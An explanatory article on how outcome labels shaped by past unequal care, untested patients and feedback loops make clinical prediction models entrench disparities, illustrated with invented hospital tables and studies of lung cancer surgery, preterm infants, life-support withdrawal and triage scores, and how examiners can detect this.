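# How biased training labels and feedback loops entrench unequal treatment, and how to detect it

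## What a label, a treatment policy and a feedback loop are

An outcome prediction model is a formula, fitted to past records, that estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient dying within six months or a borrower defaulting. Hospitals use such models to help decide whom to treat, and lenders, employers, police forces and employment services use them for similar decisions. When the records reflect unequal treatment, the predictions can entrench it. Suppose doctors have for years treated one group of patients less than others. The group does badly in the records, so the model predicts poor outcomes for its members, and doctors who see those predictions may judge treatment futile, meaning that it would help the patient too little to be worth giving. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe this case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*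 and point out that the model is accurate. The group does have worse outcomes, in part because doctors withhold a treatment that works.

### From past records to a decision

Researchers build a model from a table of past patients. Each row records what the doctors knew about a patient when they had to decide, such as age and blood results, and the outcome that followed, which is called the label. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's formula until its predicted chances match the labels as closely as possible.

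One such model is ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the chance that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, according to Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. To turn the estimate into a treatment decision, someone has to choose a threshold. A common recommendation for ADNEX is advanced surgery if the estimated chance is 10 percent or more, and conservative surgery if it is lower. The choice of threshold is a value judgement. Choosing 10 percent means accepting up to nine women who have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for each woman whose tumour is malignant, and so rating the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour at nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds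 from 5 percent (19 false alarms per cancer) to 40 percent (three for every two cancers). The training data cannot show which threshold is right. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, and that good accuracy figures alone cannot show that a model should guide care.

A treatment policy is the rule or habit that determines who receives treatment. Every hospital has one before it adopts a model, even if the policy is unwritten and amounts to what the senior doctors tend to do. A model with a threshold replaces that policy with a new one.

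The effect of a poor predicted outcome on a patient's care depends on the new rule. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, so a worse prediction leads to more care. When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, they may instead reserve it for people with a good predicted outcome, so a worse prediction leads to less care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the examples of ventilators during a pandemic and the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

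### Two potential outcomes and one record

The label in ADNEX is whether a tumour is malignant or benign, which is already determined before the surgeon does anything. Survival, by contrast, depends partly on what the surgeon does, and labels that depend on treatment need extra notation.

A patient's potential outcomes are Y1, what would happen with the treatment, and Y0, what would happen without it, where 1 means survival and 0 means death. Each patient has both, whether or not they are treated. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with two fictional heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and is dead five days later, though he would have been alive without it. His Y1 is 0 and his Y0 is 1, so the transplant killed him. Hera also receives a transplant and survives the five days, as she would have without it. Her Y1 and Y0 are both 1, so the transplant made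 no difference to her survival over that time.

A hospital can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, either Y1 (with treatment) or Y0 (without it). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. (Holland credited the framework to the statistician Donald Rubin, whose 1974 paper he thought was the first to apply these ideas to causation.) Statisticians get around the problem by estimating averages instead of individual outcomes. They use treated patients to estimate the average Y1 and untreated patients to estimate the average Y0. The difference between the two estimates the average treatment benefit, which is how much the treatment raises the chance of a good outcome. This works only if the treated and untreated patients were alike to begin with. In ordinary care they often were not, because doctors choose whom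 to treat.

What goes into the record is easier to write down. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, express it as

Y = (1 − D) × Y0 + D × Y1

where D is 1 for a patient who had the treatment and 0 for a patient who did not. The treatment picks out one of the two potential outcomes, and that one ends up in the database, usually in a column with a heading like "survived" and no mention of treatment at all. For a whole group, if the doctors' choices within it had nothing to do with prognosis, the formula becomes

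recorded survival = (share treated × survival if treated) + (share untreated × survival if untreated).

The two shares come from the treatment policy. A survival label therefore reflects both the illness and how doctors treated it, so a new policy will change the recorded figure even if the patients and their illness stay the same, unless the treatment makes no difference to anyone. Mishler and Dalmasso prove a more general version that doesn't need the condition about prognosis. In effect, they do the calculation separately for each kind of patient, taking into account characteristics that doctors saw but that are missing from the database.

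### An invented hospital

A made-up case with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Two groups of patients, A and B, have the same illness and respond to treatment in the same way. Doctors have treated most of group A and less than a third of group B, and within each group they chose whom to treat without regard to prognosis.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
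| Survival if treated | 60% | 60% |
| Survival if untreated | 20% | 20% |
| Share treated in the past | 80% | 30% |
| Survivors among the treated | 480 of 800 | 180 of 300 |
| Survivors among the untreated | 40 of 200 | 140 of 700 |
| Recorded survival | 52% | 32% |

Treatment raises survival by 40 percentage points in both groups, so the 50-point gap in treatment accounts for the entire 20-point gap in recorded survival (50 percent of 40 is 20). But someone who has only the bottom row cannot know that. The same 52 and 32 percent would appear if doctors had treated 80 percent of each group and B had a deadlier form of the illness, which 40 percent survived with treatment and nobody survived without it. A model fitted to survival labels alone would receive the same information in both cases, even though B's lower survival is due to care in the invented hospital and to the illness in the alternative.

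### From the self-fulfilling prophecy to performative prediction

The worry that a prediction can create evidence for itself is older than machine learning. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a solvent bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the outset but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

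Merton was mainly interested in race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work at plants that were on strike, which the unionists took as confirmation of their view. Merton had some evidence that the exclusion came first, since Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in the industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. He saw the same pattern in schooling. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, while one of its politicians cited the small number of Black physicians as a sign of inferiority. Much as in the invented hospital, people withhold something useful from a group, the group does worse, and people treat the worse result as a fact about the group.

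Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, counted a belief as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He doubted that the schooling example passes this test. If white officials withheld money out of hatred and fear, and the belief in inferiority was a rationalisation, correcting the belief would have changed nothing. The same doubt applies to prediction models. If doctors would undertreat group B whatever a model predicted, the model does not sustain the unequal care, and switching the model off would not help.

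A prediction can also be self-defeating, meaning that its use makes the predicted outcome less likely. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and left it aside. Much of medicine aims to make predictions self-defeating. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, gives the example of a woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and has her breast tissue removed so that the cancer cannot develop there. Mertens contrasts her with Chris, a coma patient who dies after tests predict a poor outcome and the doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction. The prediction would have come true whether or not Chris could have recovered with treatment. In the notation above, withdrawing treatment guarantees that Y0 is recorded and Y1 stays unknown. As Mertens stresses, the people who made the prediction never receive an error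 signal, so they have nothing to learn from.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was hopeless because people would react to any forecast published with enough authority. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecaster could in principle allow for the reaction. If the outcome varies with the forecast without jumps, at least one forecast will still be correct after publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in *Performative Prediction* and note that the debate did not influence statistics or machine learning. Standard machine learning theory continued to assume that a model's predictions cannot affect the process that generates the data.

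Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020 and gave the subject its present name, performative prediction, which means prediction where using the model changes the outcomes or the population it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs the apology rather than describing something that already existed. The 2020 theory treats the data as a function of the deployed model and shows when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the data it produced.

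Retraining turns a single self-fulfilling prediction into a feedback loop, in which predictions change decisions, decisions change the data, and the data train the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to move a patient from life-saving to supportive care, which adds a death to the model's next training set. The other predicts readmission after discharge, and a high score brings follow-up visits that keep the patient at home, which removes a readmission from that model's next training set. The two models could be equally accurate when researchers first test them.

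### How examiners score accuracy and fairness

The most common accuracy figure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 on 894 later patients, so it scores a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour above a randomly chosen woman with a benign one about 91 times in 100. The AUC measures only how the model ranks people. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

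A model is calibrated within groups if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs in each group. For example, among people given a 30 percent chance, the outcome might occur for 60 out of 200 in one group and 15 out of 50 in another. In the invented hospital, a model that gave every patient in A a 52 percent chance of survival and every patient in B a 32 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated within groups on the past records.

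Two further measures apply once a threshold has turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model predicted would have it, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model predicted would have it. An example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) meets neither requirement, because the two groups have true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4.

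Demographic parity requires only that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate, for instance 40 in every 100 people. It doesn't depend on what later happened to anyone, and Hardt and colleagues object that it would rule out even a perfect predictor when the true rates differ between groups. Calibration within groups and equalized odds compare predictions with labels that record what happened, so any effect of past care on those labels also affects these measures.

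### What an examiner has to find out

Anyone judging such a model, before or after a hospital adopts it, must answer three questions. The first is whether past care shaped the labels. Answering it requires knowing who received treatment as well as who survived, so the bottom row of the table is not enough. The second is whether using the model will widen the gap between the groups. That depends on the decision rule as much as on the labels, since a patient with low predicted survival may get more treatment or less. The third is whether a wider gap would appear in the fairness measure that the hospital has chosen to monitor.

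## Checking whether past care shaped the outcomes: how unequal treatment becomes a prediction of futility

In the invented hospital, a patient in group B has a 60 percent chance of surviving with treatment. The predicted survival is 32 percent, which describes past patients in group B, most of whom went without treatment. A doctor who mistakes that prediction for the patient's chance with treatment may take the effect of unequal care as evidence that treatment is futile.

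### How large the mistake is

The formula for recorded survival works equally well for the risk of death:

recorded risk = (untreated risk × share untreated) + (treated risk × share treated)

In the invented hospital, the untreated risk is 80 percent and the treated risk is 40 percent in both groups. The formula gives 80 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.8 = 48 percent for group A and 80 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 = 68 percent for group B. A model fitted to these records predicts those rates, and both accurately describe what happened.

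Subtracting the treated risk from both sides leaves the error that a doctor makes by reading the prediction as the risk with treatment:

recorded risk − treated risk = share untreated × (untreated risk − treated risk)

The term in brackets is the treatment benefit, 40 points here. The prediction therefore overstates a treated patient's risk by 8 points in group A and by 28 points in group B. The error grows with the share of the group that doctors left untreated and with how well the treatment works, so it is largest where withholding treatment causes the most deaths.

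Suppose the ward considers treatment futile when predicted survival is below 40 percent. It then treats patients in group A, whose predicted survival is 52 percent, but not those in group B, whose predicted survival is 32 percent, even though treatment would save 40 more of every 100 patients in either group. If doctors had never treated anyone in group B, the records would show 20 percent survival for that group and include no treated patients whose outcomes could show that treatment helps.

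De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, review how machine learning can reproduce such errors. They note that hospitals never record many of the clinical actions that influence an outcome, so developers often cannot account for treatment. They also describe an error that can occur without past unfairness. Doctors may have been right to withhold a treatment that did not work at the time, but those patients' deaths stay in the training data after a better treatment arrives.

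### Why deleting the group variable does not help

Suppose the invented hospital tries to fix this by removing the column that records each patient's group, but keeps the one that records their district. The south of the city has 900 patients from group B and 100 from group A, and 340 of these 1,000 patients survived. The north has 900 from A and 100 from B, and 500 of them survived.

A model trained without the group variable predicts 34 percent survival in the south and 50 percent in the north. The average prediction is 48.4 percent for group A and 35.6 percent for group B, so nearly two thirds of the original 20-point gap remains. The 100 southern patients from group A, which had good care, now also get the 34 percent prediction.

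Real records contain many such stand-ins, or proxies. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, give the example of a health condition that acts as a proxy for race, and warn that proxies can overlap and that developers cannot always identify them. The label would mislead even without proxies, because every patient in the invented hospital would get a survival prediction of 42 percent, 18 points below survival with treatment.

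### Surgery for early lung cancer

Bach, Cramer and Warren looked for this pattern in real patients in *Racial differences in the treatment of early-stage lung cancer* (1999). They studied people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, with non-small-cell lung cancer at a stage when surgery can cure it. The study included nearly 11,000 patients, according to California Healthline's *LUNG CANCER*, and surgeons operated on 76.7 percent of the white patients and 64 percent of the Black patients. Five years after diagnosis, 34.1 percent of the white patients and 26.4 percent of the Black patients were alive.

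Survival was similar in the two groups among patients who had surgery, and also among those who did not. Adjusting for factors that predict survival or fitness for surgery did not change the result. Bach and colleagues concluded that the lower rate of surgery "largely explained" the lower survival of Black patients.

The formula limits how much of the survival gap the difference in surgery rates can explain, and therefore how strongly to read "largely." If every white patient without surgery had died, survival among white patients with surgery would have been 44.5 percent (34.1 divided by 0.767), so survival with and without surgery cannot have differed by more than 44.5 points. The 12.7-point gap in surgery can then account for at most 5.6 points of the 7.7-point gap in survival. At least two points must have another source, such as later care or other illnesses.

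Black patients with early-stage non-small cell lung cancer have remained less likely than white patients to receive curative treatment. Olivia Lynch and colleagues at Yale studied 28,287 Medicare patients diagnosed between 2005 and 2019 (HealthDay, *Racial disparities persist in curative treatment for early-stage non-small cell lung cancer*, 2026). Between the earliest and latest years, the adjusted share who received curative treatment rose from 73.9 to 78.4 percent for Black patients and from 83.3 to 86.8 percent for white patients, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The share who had surgery fell from 52.3 to 43.7 percent for Black patients and from 65.9 to 53.1 percent for white patients, according to AJMC (March 2026), a managed-care journal. A survival model trained on these patients is therefore still trained on data in which Black patients had surgery less often.

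Patients' refusals, as well as doctors' decisions, contribute to the difference in treatment. Lung Cancer Foundation of America's *Racial disparities in lung cancer* describes a study in which Black patients' odds of being offered surgery were 0.75 times those of white patients, and their odds of refusing an offer were 1.98 times as high. The label is the same whether the surgeon didn't offer surgery or the patient refused it, but the remedies differ, because a hospital that finds many refusals has to ask why patients distrust the offer.

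AJMC (June 2026) reported that in US counties with the highest levels of racial inequity, two-year survival with this cancer was 10 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients. In the least segregated counties, there was almost no difference. Biology is a poor explanation for a gap that depends on where people live. The comparison supports a social cause, but it doesn't identify surgery as that cause, because treatment is only one of the things that vary between such counties.

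### Infants born at the edge of survival

The effect of treatment on recorded outcomes is easiest to see where nobody survives without it. *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) covers 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks of pregnancy at 24 US hospitals. Most received active treatment, meaning any potentially lifesaving measure after birth, such as a breathing tube. The other 658 received only comfort care, and all of them died within a day.

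| Weeks of pregnancy | Share treated | Survival if treated | Recorded survival, all infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.1% | 23.1% | 5.1% |
| 23 | 71.8% | 33.3% | 23.6% |
| 24 | 97.1% | 56.6% | 54.9% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 81.6% | 81.4% |

With untreated survival at zero, the last column should, by the formula, equal the product of the two before it, and it does to within half a percentage point in every row. The 5 percent survival rate that parents hear for births at 22 weeks therefore mostly reflects how seldom doctors treat these infants.

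Hospitals differ widely in how often they treat infants born at 22 weeks. The middle half of hospitals ranged from treating 7.7 percent of these infants to treating all of them. Rysavy and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for differences between patients, hospitals' treatment rates accounted for 78 percent of the variation in survival between hospitals at 22 and 23 weeks. The figure fell to 22 percent at 24 weeks and to zero at 25 and 26 weeks, when nearly every hospital treats nearly every infant. General differences in hospital quality would be unlikely to produce that pattern, because better hospitals should also have better survival at 26 weeks.

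Doctors chose which infants to treat, so the 23.1 percent is still not the survival rate the untreated infants would have had with treatment. Among infants born at 22 weeks, 27.8 percent of the treated had been exposed before birth to steroids, which help the lungs mature, compared with 4.7 percent of the untreated. This suggests the figure is too high for the untreated infants. But the review *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants* cites individual centres with a consistently active approach where 50 to 70 percent survive even at 22 weeks, so the survival rate at a hospital with little practice at treating such infants may understate what treatment can achieve.

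### Deaths after doctors withdraw life support

In intensive care, too, many outcomes follow a decision to stop treatment. As many as 70 percent of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, according to *Burying our mistakes*. Researchers have tried to estimate how these patients would have fared with treatment by finding similar patients who stayed on life support and by asking experts.

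The first approach comes from TRACK-TBI, a study of traumatic brain injury. Harvard Gazette's *Brain-injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024) describes how investigators used data on 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 US trauma centres to model each patient's likelihood of having life support withdrawn. They then matched 80 of the 90 patients who had died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar likelihood but whose treatment continued. Of the 56 matched patients whose treatment continued and who were followed to six months, 31 had died. More than 30 percent of the 25 survivors, or about 8 of the 56, regained at least partial independence. Among the patients most likely to have had life support withdrawn, none had recovered that far at six months, though some had at twelve.

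Matching can account only for what was recorded. Families know things that no database holds, such as what the patient would have wanted, and doctors may have seen signs that nobody wrote down. If those signs were bad, the patients who died were sicker than the patients they were matched with.

Outcome labels can also miss late recoveries. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) reports that, among one hospital's patients, more than a third of those fully dependent at three months were at least partly independent by two years. A model trained on three-month outcomes would count all these patients as failures. Patients who recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, but doctors often withdraw life-sustaining treatment within three days.

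Cardiac arrest can also leave patients in a coma. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, warned that withdrawing life support may bias models trained on these patients. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, then tried to measure the problem using expert opinion. Of 2,391 patients at a centre in Pittsburgh, 620 woke and left hospital, 340 had a clearly poor outcome, and 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery unknown. Of those 1,431, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, some perhaps after less intensive care. Thirty-eight specialists, working in groups of three or four, reviewed these deaths, and each estimated the patient's chance of waking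 and surviving had treatment continued.

The paper's headline result is that at least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more in 63.8 percent of cases. This is a generous count, since it requires only one expert's estimate. All the experts who reviewed a case agreed on a chance of at least 1 percent in only 15.9 percent of cases, and on at least 10 percent in 18 of 1,431 cases. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where such patients usually die after treatment is withdrawn. The study shows that specialists disagree about how many of these deaths treatment could have prevented. The researchers did not analyze the results by race because the hospital's records of race were unreliable.

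### Prophecies that change the outcome and prophecies that change only the route

In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) explain why more records of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Chris, the coma patient, died after doctors acted on a poor prognosis. If Chris would have recovered with continued treatment, the prediction was a transformative self-fulfilling prophecy, because acting on it changed the outcome. If Chris would have done badly anyway, it was an operative one, because acting on it changed only how the outcome came about.

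The hospital records the same death in both cases. But when a test wrongly predicts a good outcome, treatment continues, the patient does badly and the doctors see the mistake, so feedback corrects only the predictions that are too optimistic.

An operative prophecy may not harm the patient, but Mertens and colleagues argue that it is equally worthless as evidence because nobody can tell it from a transformative one. The straightforward way to find out would be to continue treatment after a credible poor prognosis, but this would be unethical because it could leave the patient in the condition that the family and doctors wanted to avoid.

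Data from a Paris intensive-care unit give a rough idea of how much withdrawing life support can inflate the apparent accuracy of a prognosis. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* (Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors withdrew life support from 60.8 percent of patients with a poor prognosis and 4.5 percent of those with a good one. When the team had used at least six kinds of test, its prognosis was right for 84.3 percent of patients. That fell to 73.5 percent after excluding patients whose life support was, or might have been, withdrawn. Some of the drop may come from losing easy cases, because doctors are more likely to stop treatment when the outlook is plainly hopeless.

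Mertens later broke the mechanism into four conditions. Someone must find the prediction credible, someone must act on it, that action must be able to affect the outcome, and the predicted outcome must occur. An examiner can look for each of these on the ward. For example, staff may believe a prognosis by default if a bedside monitor displays it before any specialist has looked at the data.

### Who has life support withdrawn

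In American data on brain and spinal injury, doctors withdrew life support less often from Black patients than from white patients, even though Black patients often receive less care. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral* (Hennessey, Martin and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,121 patients with severe traumatic brain injury. Doctors withdrew life support from 32.0 percent of white patients, 16.3 percent of Hispanic patients and 14.3 percent of Black patients. White patients were much older (a median of 51 against 33 for Black patients), but after adjustment for age and severity, the odds of withdrawal for Black patients were still about half those for white patients. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury* reports odds for Black patients that were 0.38 times those for white patients.

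The data on premature infants show a similar pattern. The characteristics that Rysavy and colleagues list imply that doctors actively treated about 32 percent of Black infants born at 22 weeks, 15 percent of white infants and 10 percent of white Hispanic infants. The numbers are small (79 treated infants in all), and part of the difference may come from which hospitals the mothers used.

Hennessey and colleagues suggest religion, culture, socioeconomic status and medical literacy as possible reasons for the difference, and *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* adds mistrust and poor communication, but neither study investigated which of these matter. Less withdrawal is not necessarily better care, since some patients would not have wanted treatment to continue. If a prediction model's label is death in hospital, withdrawal adds more deaths to the records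 of white patients than to those of Black patients with equal injuries, so the model would predict that white patients do worse.

Age shows more clearly how futility judgements can build in pessimism. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of 81 studies of severe brain injury, reports that older age predicts withdrawal more strongly than injury severity does, and that age seems to influence the decision more than clinical criteria alone would justify. An examiner who checks only for racial differences would miss this effect.

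### A birth calculator and a triage score

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another or attempt a vaginal birth, which may still end in a caesarean. *Development of a Nomogram for Prediction of Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (Grobman and colleagues, 2007) presents a calculator for her chance of success, built from the records of more than 7,000 American women. It used her age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, the reason for the first caesarean, and whether she was African American or Hispanic. Identifying her as either African American or Hispanic roughly halved the predicted odds, which would lower a 60 percent chance to about 43 percent.

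The label was how labour ended, which depends partly on when the obstetrician decides to stop waiting and operate. If obstetricians stopped waiting sooner with Black women, the effect of that habit would appear in the calculator's race term as if it were a characteristic of the women. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, pointed out that marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success in the underlying data, but that the calculator left them out. A low score can also be self-fulfilling, because if it leads a woman to choose a planned caesarean, she will not have a vaginal birth.

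Group differences also entered pandemic triage through the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives a patient 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems. Many American plans for ventilator shortages ranked patients by SOFA and gave those with the highest scores the lowest priority. Experts had chosen the points, so they were not learned from biased labels. But the kidney points depend largely on blood creatinine, which tends to be higher in Black patients, partly because chronic kidney disease is more common among them.

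Ashana and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, compared SOFA scores with actual deaths among 113,158 Black and white patients at 27 hospitals. The scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of one triage plan, 9.4 percent of Black patients were wrongly excluded from the highest priority group. Removing creatinine from the score reduced the error. But if these hospitals withdrew life support less often from Black patients, as the brain-injury data suggest they might have, some of the apparent overestimate reflects different end-of-life decisions rather than a fault in the score.

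### Whether AI is worse than a clinician's own judgement

Doctors judged treatments futile long before anyone built a model to help them, and they have never agreed on what futility means. Prince and colleagues distinguish a quantitative sense, where the chance or size of the benefit is too small, from a qualitative sense, where the patient might survive but with too poor a quality of life. Doctors also sometimes tell families that treatment is futile when the real reason for withholding it is cost. A survival model can inform only the quantitative judgement, and even then any cut-off, such as a 1 percent chance of recovery, is arbitrary, because someone who would otherwise die may reasonably want to take a smaller chance.

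Prince and colleagues accept that a model that learns from the results of its own predictions could make self-fulfilling prophecies worse. They propose giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and argue that AI might then be "only as problematic as self-fulfilling clinical predictions". Large datasets might also let developers find patients whose doctors had no AI prediction, or who received treatment despite a poor one. They add that individual doctors' judgements are also prone to bias, and that a model is easier to examine for bias than a person.

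This condition is hard to satisfy for the Pittsburgh cardiac arrest patients, because the records cannot show how much weight to give the 1,431 uncertain deaths. Counting them all as failures gives a good outcome in 26 percent of cases. Giving them no weight leaves 960 patients, of whom 65 percent did well, and a model trained on those 960 would be far too optimistic about patients like those who died. Any partial weight gives a figure in between. Elmer and colleagues object to excluding such patients because those who remain are not representative.

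Clinicians also have an advantage as a group because their disagreements produce evidence about treatment. Rysavy and colleagues could measure the effect of treatment on survival at 22 weeks because some hospitals treated every infant and others treated none. If all 24 hospitals had followed the same model with the same threshold, much of that evidence would not exist. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that the influence on outcomes becomes more pervasive as more hospitals use AI predictions. A model could match the average doctor's accuracy and still make the mistakes they share harder to discover.

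### Two checks on the records

An examiner who suspects that past care shaped the labels should start by comparing the share of each group that received treatment among patients of equal severity. Severity has to be measured before the treatment decision, and the measure should not itself depend on unequal care, since doctors who test one group less will record less illness in it. Raw percentages are not enough because the groups may also differ in other ways, such as the 18-year difference in median age between white and Black brain-injury patients. It also helps to separate the figures by hospital and to count offers and refusals as well as treatments.

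If the shares differ, the next step is to compare outcomes among treated patients only. In the invented hospital, 60 percent of treated patients survive in each group, so the 20-point gap in recorded survival disappears. But that comparison was fair only because doctors chose patients without regard to prognosis. Suppose instead that half of each group is mildly ill and half severely ill, and that doctors treat the mildly ill first. Treatment still adds 40 points to everyone's chance of survival, raising it from 40 to 80 percent for the mildly ill and from 0 to 40 percent for the severely ill.

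| Survivors | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Mild, untreated | no patients | 80 of 200 |
| Severe, treated | 120 of 300 | no patients |
| Severe, untreated | 0 of 200 | 0 of 500 |
| All treated patients | 65% | 80% |
| Recorded survival, whole group | 52% | 32% |

Recorded survival is still 52 and 32 percent. But among treated patients, survival now appears 15 points higher in group B than in group A, because only group B's mildest cases got treatment. An examiner might conclude that the hospital serves group B well. Comparing patients of equal severity corrects this error by showing that 80 percent of treated patients with mild illness survive in both groups.

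Selection can also hide a real difference. If group B did have a deadlier form of the illness, treating only its fittest patients could still raise survival among the treated to group A's level. Surgeons may likewise have operated only on unusually fit Black patients with lung cancer, in which case similar survival after surgery would not prove that the two groups had the same outlook. Bach and colleagues found the same result after adjusting for fitness, which makes this less likely, but they could adjust only for what had been recorded.

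Neither check can fill the table's empty cells. The hospital treated no severely ill patients in group B, so its records cannot show how such patients would respond to treatment. The examiner can use the 40 percent survival rate of severely ill treated patients in group A, assuming that the two groups respond alike, or look for another hospital that treats severely ill patients in group B.

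## Checking what is missing from the labels: untested patients, unseen outcomes and proxies

Doctors' choices shaped the outcomes at the invented hospital, but its survival column recorded those outcomes accurately. Many labels are less reliable. A patient can be recorded as healthy because nobody ran the test, a rejected borrower has no repayment history, and cost may be used as a proxy for illness. Comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other will not expose these faults, because the recorded outcomes are wrong or missing.

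### Patients whom nobody tested

Developers usually take the label for a disease from test results in a hospital's electronic records, because paying clinicians to read thousands of charts is too expensive. They usually count patients who never had the test as negative, according to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022). Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, do this automatically because their definition of sepsis relies on laboratory results. Excluding untested patients also has a drawback, since the resulting model may apply only to the small fraction of patients who get tested.

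Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in the share of patients tested. Statisticians call an outcome censored when it is hidden from them. Undertesting means that one group gets fewer tests than another at equal risk. Either can occur without the other. Doctors can test a healthier group less because its risk is lower, which is disparate censorship but not undertesting. A sicker group tested at the same overall rate as everyone else is undertested, because its higher risk warrants more tests.

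Suppose the invented hospital also wants to predict who has a certain infection. The infection is equally common in both groups and the test is always right, but doctors test group A twice as often. Within each group, infected and uninfected patients are equally likely to be tested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Infected | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 800 | 400 |
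| Infections found | 80 | 40 |
| Infected but recorded as healthy | 20 | 60 |
| Recorded infection rate | 8% | 4% |

The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of infected patients whom doctors tested. Here that is 10 percent times 0.8, or 8 percent, for group A, and 10 percent times 0.4, or 4 percent, for group B. A model fitted to these records gives group B half the risk of group A. It would also pass an accuracy check, because the records the hospital holds back for checking have the same gaps. If the hospital then tests only patients with a predicted risk of 5 percent or more, it stops testing group B and finds none of that group's infections.

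The share of tests that come back positive can help show whether doctors apply the same standard to both groups. Here it is 10 percent in each (80 of 800 and 40 of 400), as it should be if the infection is equally common. But real doctors test the people who look ill. Suppose they found 90 infections with their 800 tests in group A and, by testing only the most obvious cases, 60 with their 400 in group B. The positive rates would be 11 and 15 percent. A higher rate in the less tested group suggests that doctors want stronger signs of illness before they test its members. This isn't proof, because the rate is an average over everyone tested, and one group may have more patients who are so ill that any doctor would test them. Chang and colleagues suggest threshold tests, statistical models that estimate how high a patient's risk must be in each group before doctors order the test.

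To see when undertesting harms a model, researchers simulated two groups of equal size in which ten characteristics determined exactly who had the disease. They trained one model on true disease status and another on the status that doctors would have recorded, and compared how well each model ranked patients.

When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, a gap in AUC appeared between the groups and grew as the standard for testing became stricter. When they undertested the lower-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of its cases, because it had so few. Gaps also appeared when the disease took a different form in each group, as heart attacks can in women and men, and the signs that prompted a test were a poor guide to who was ill.

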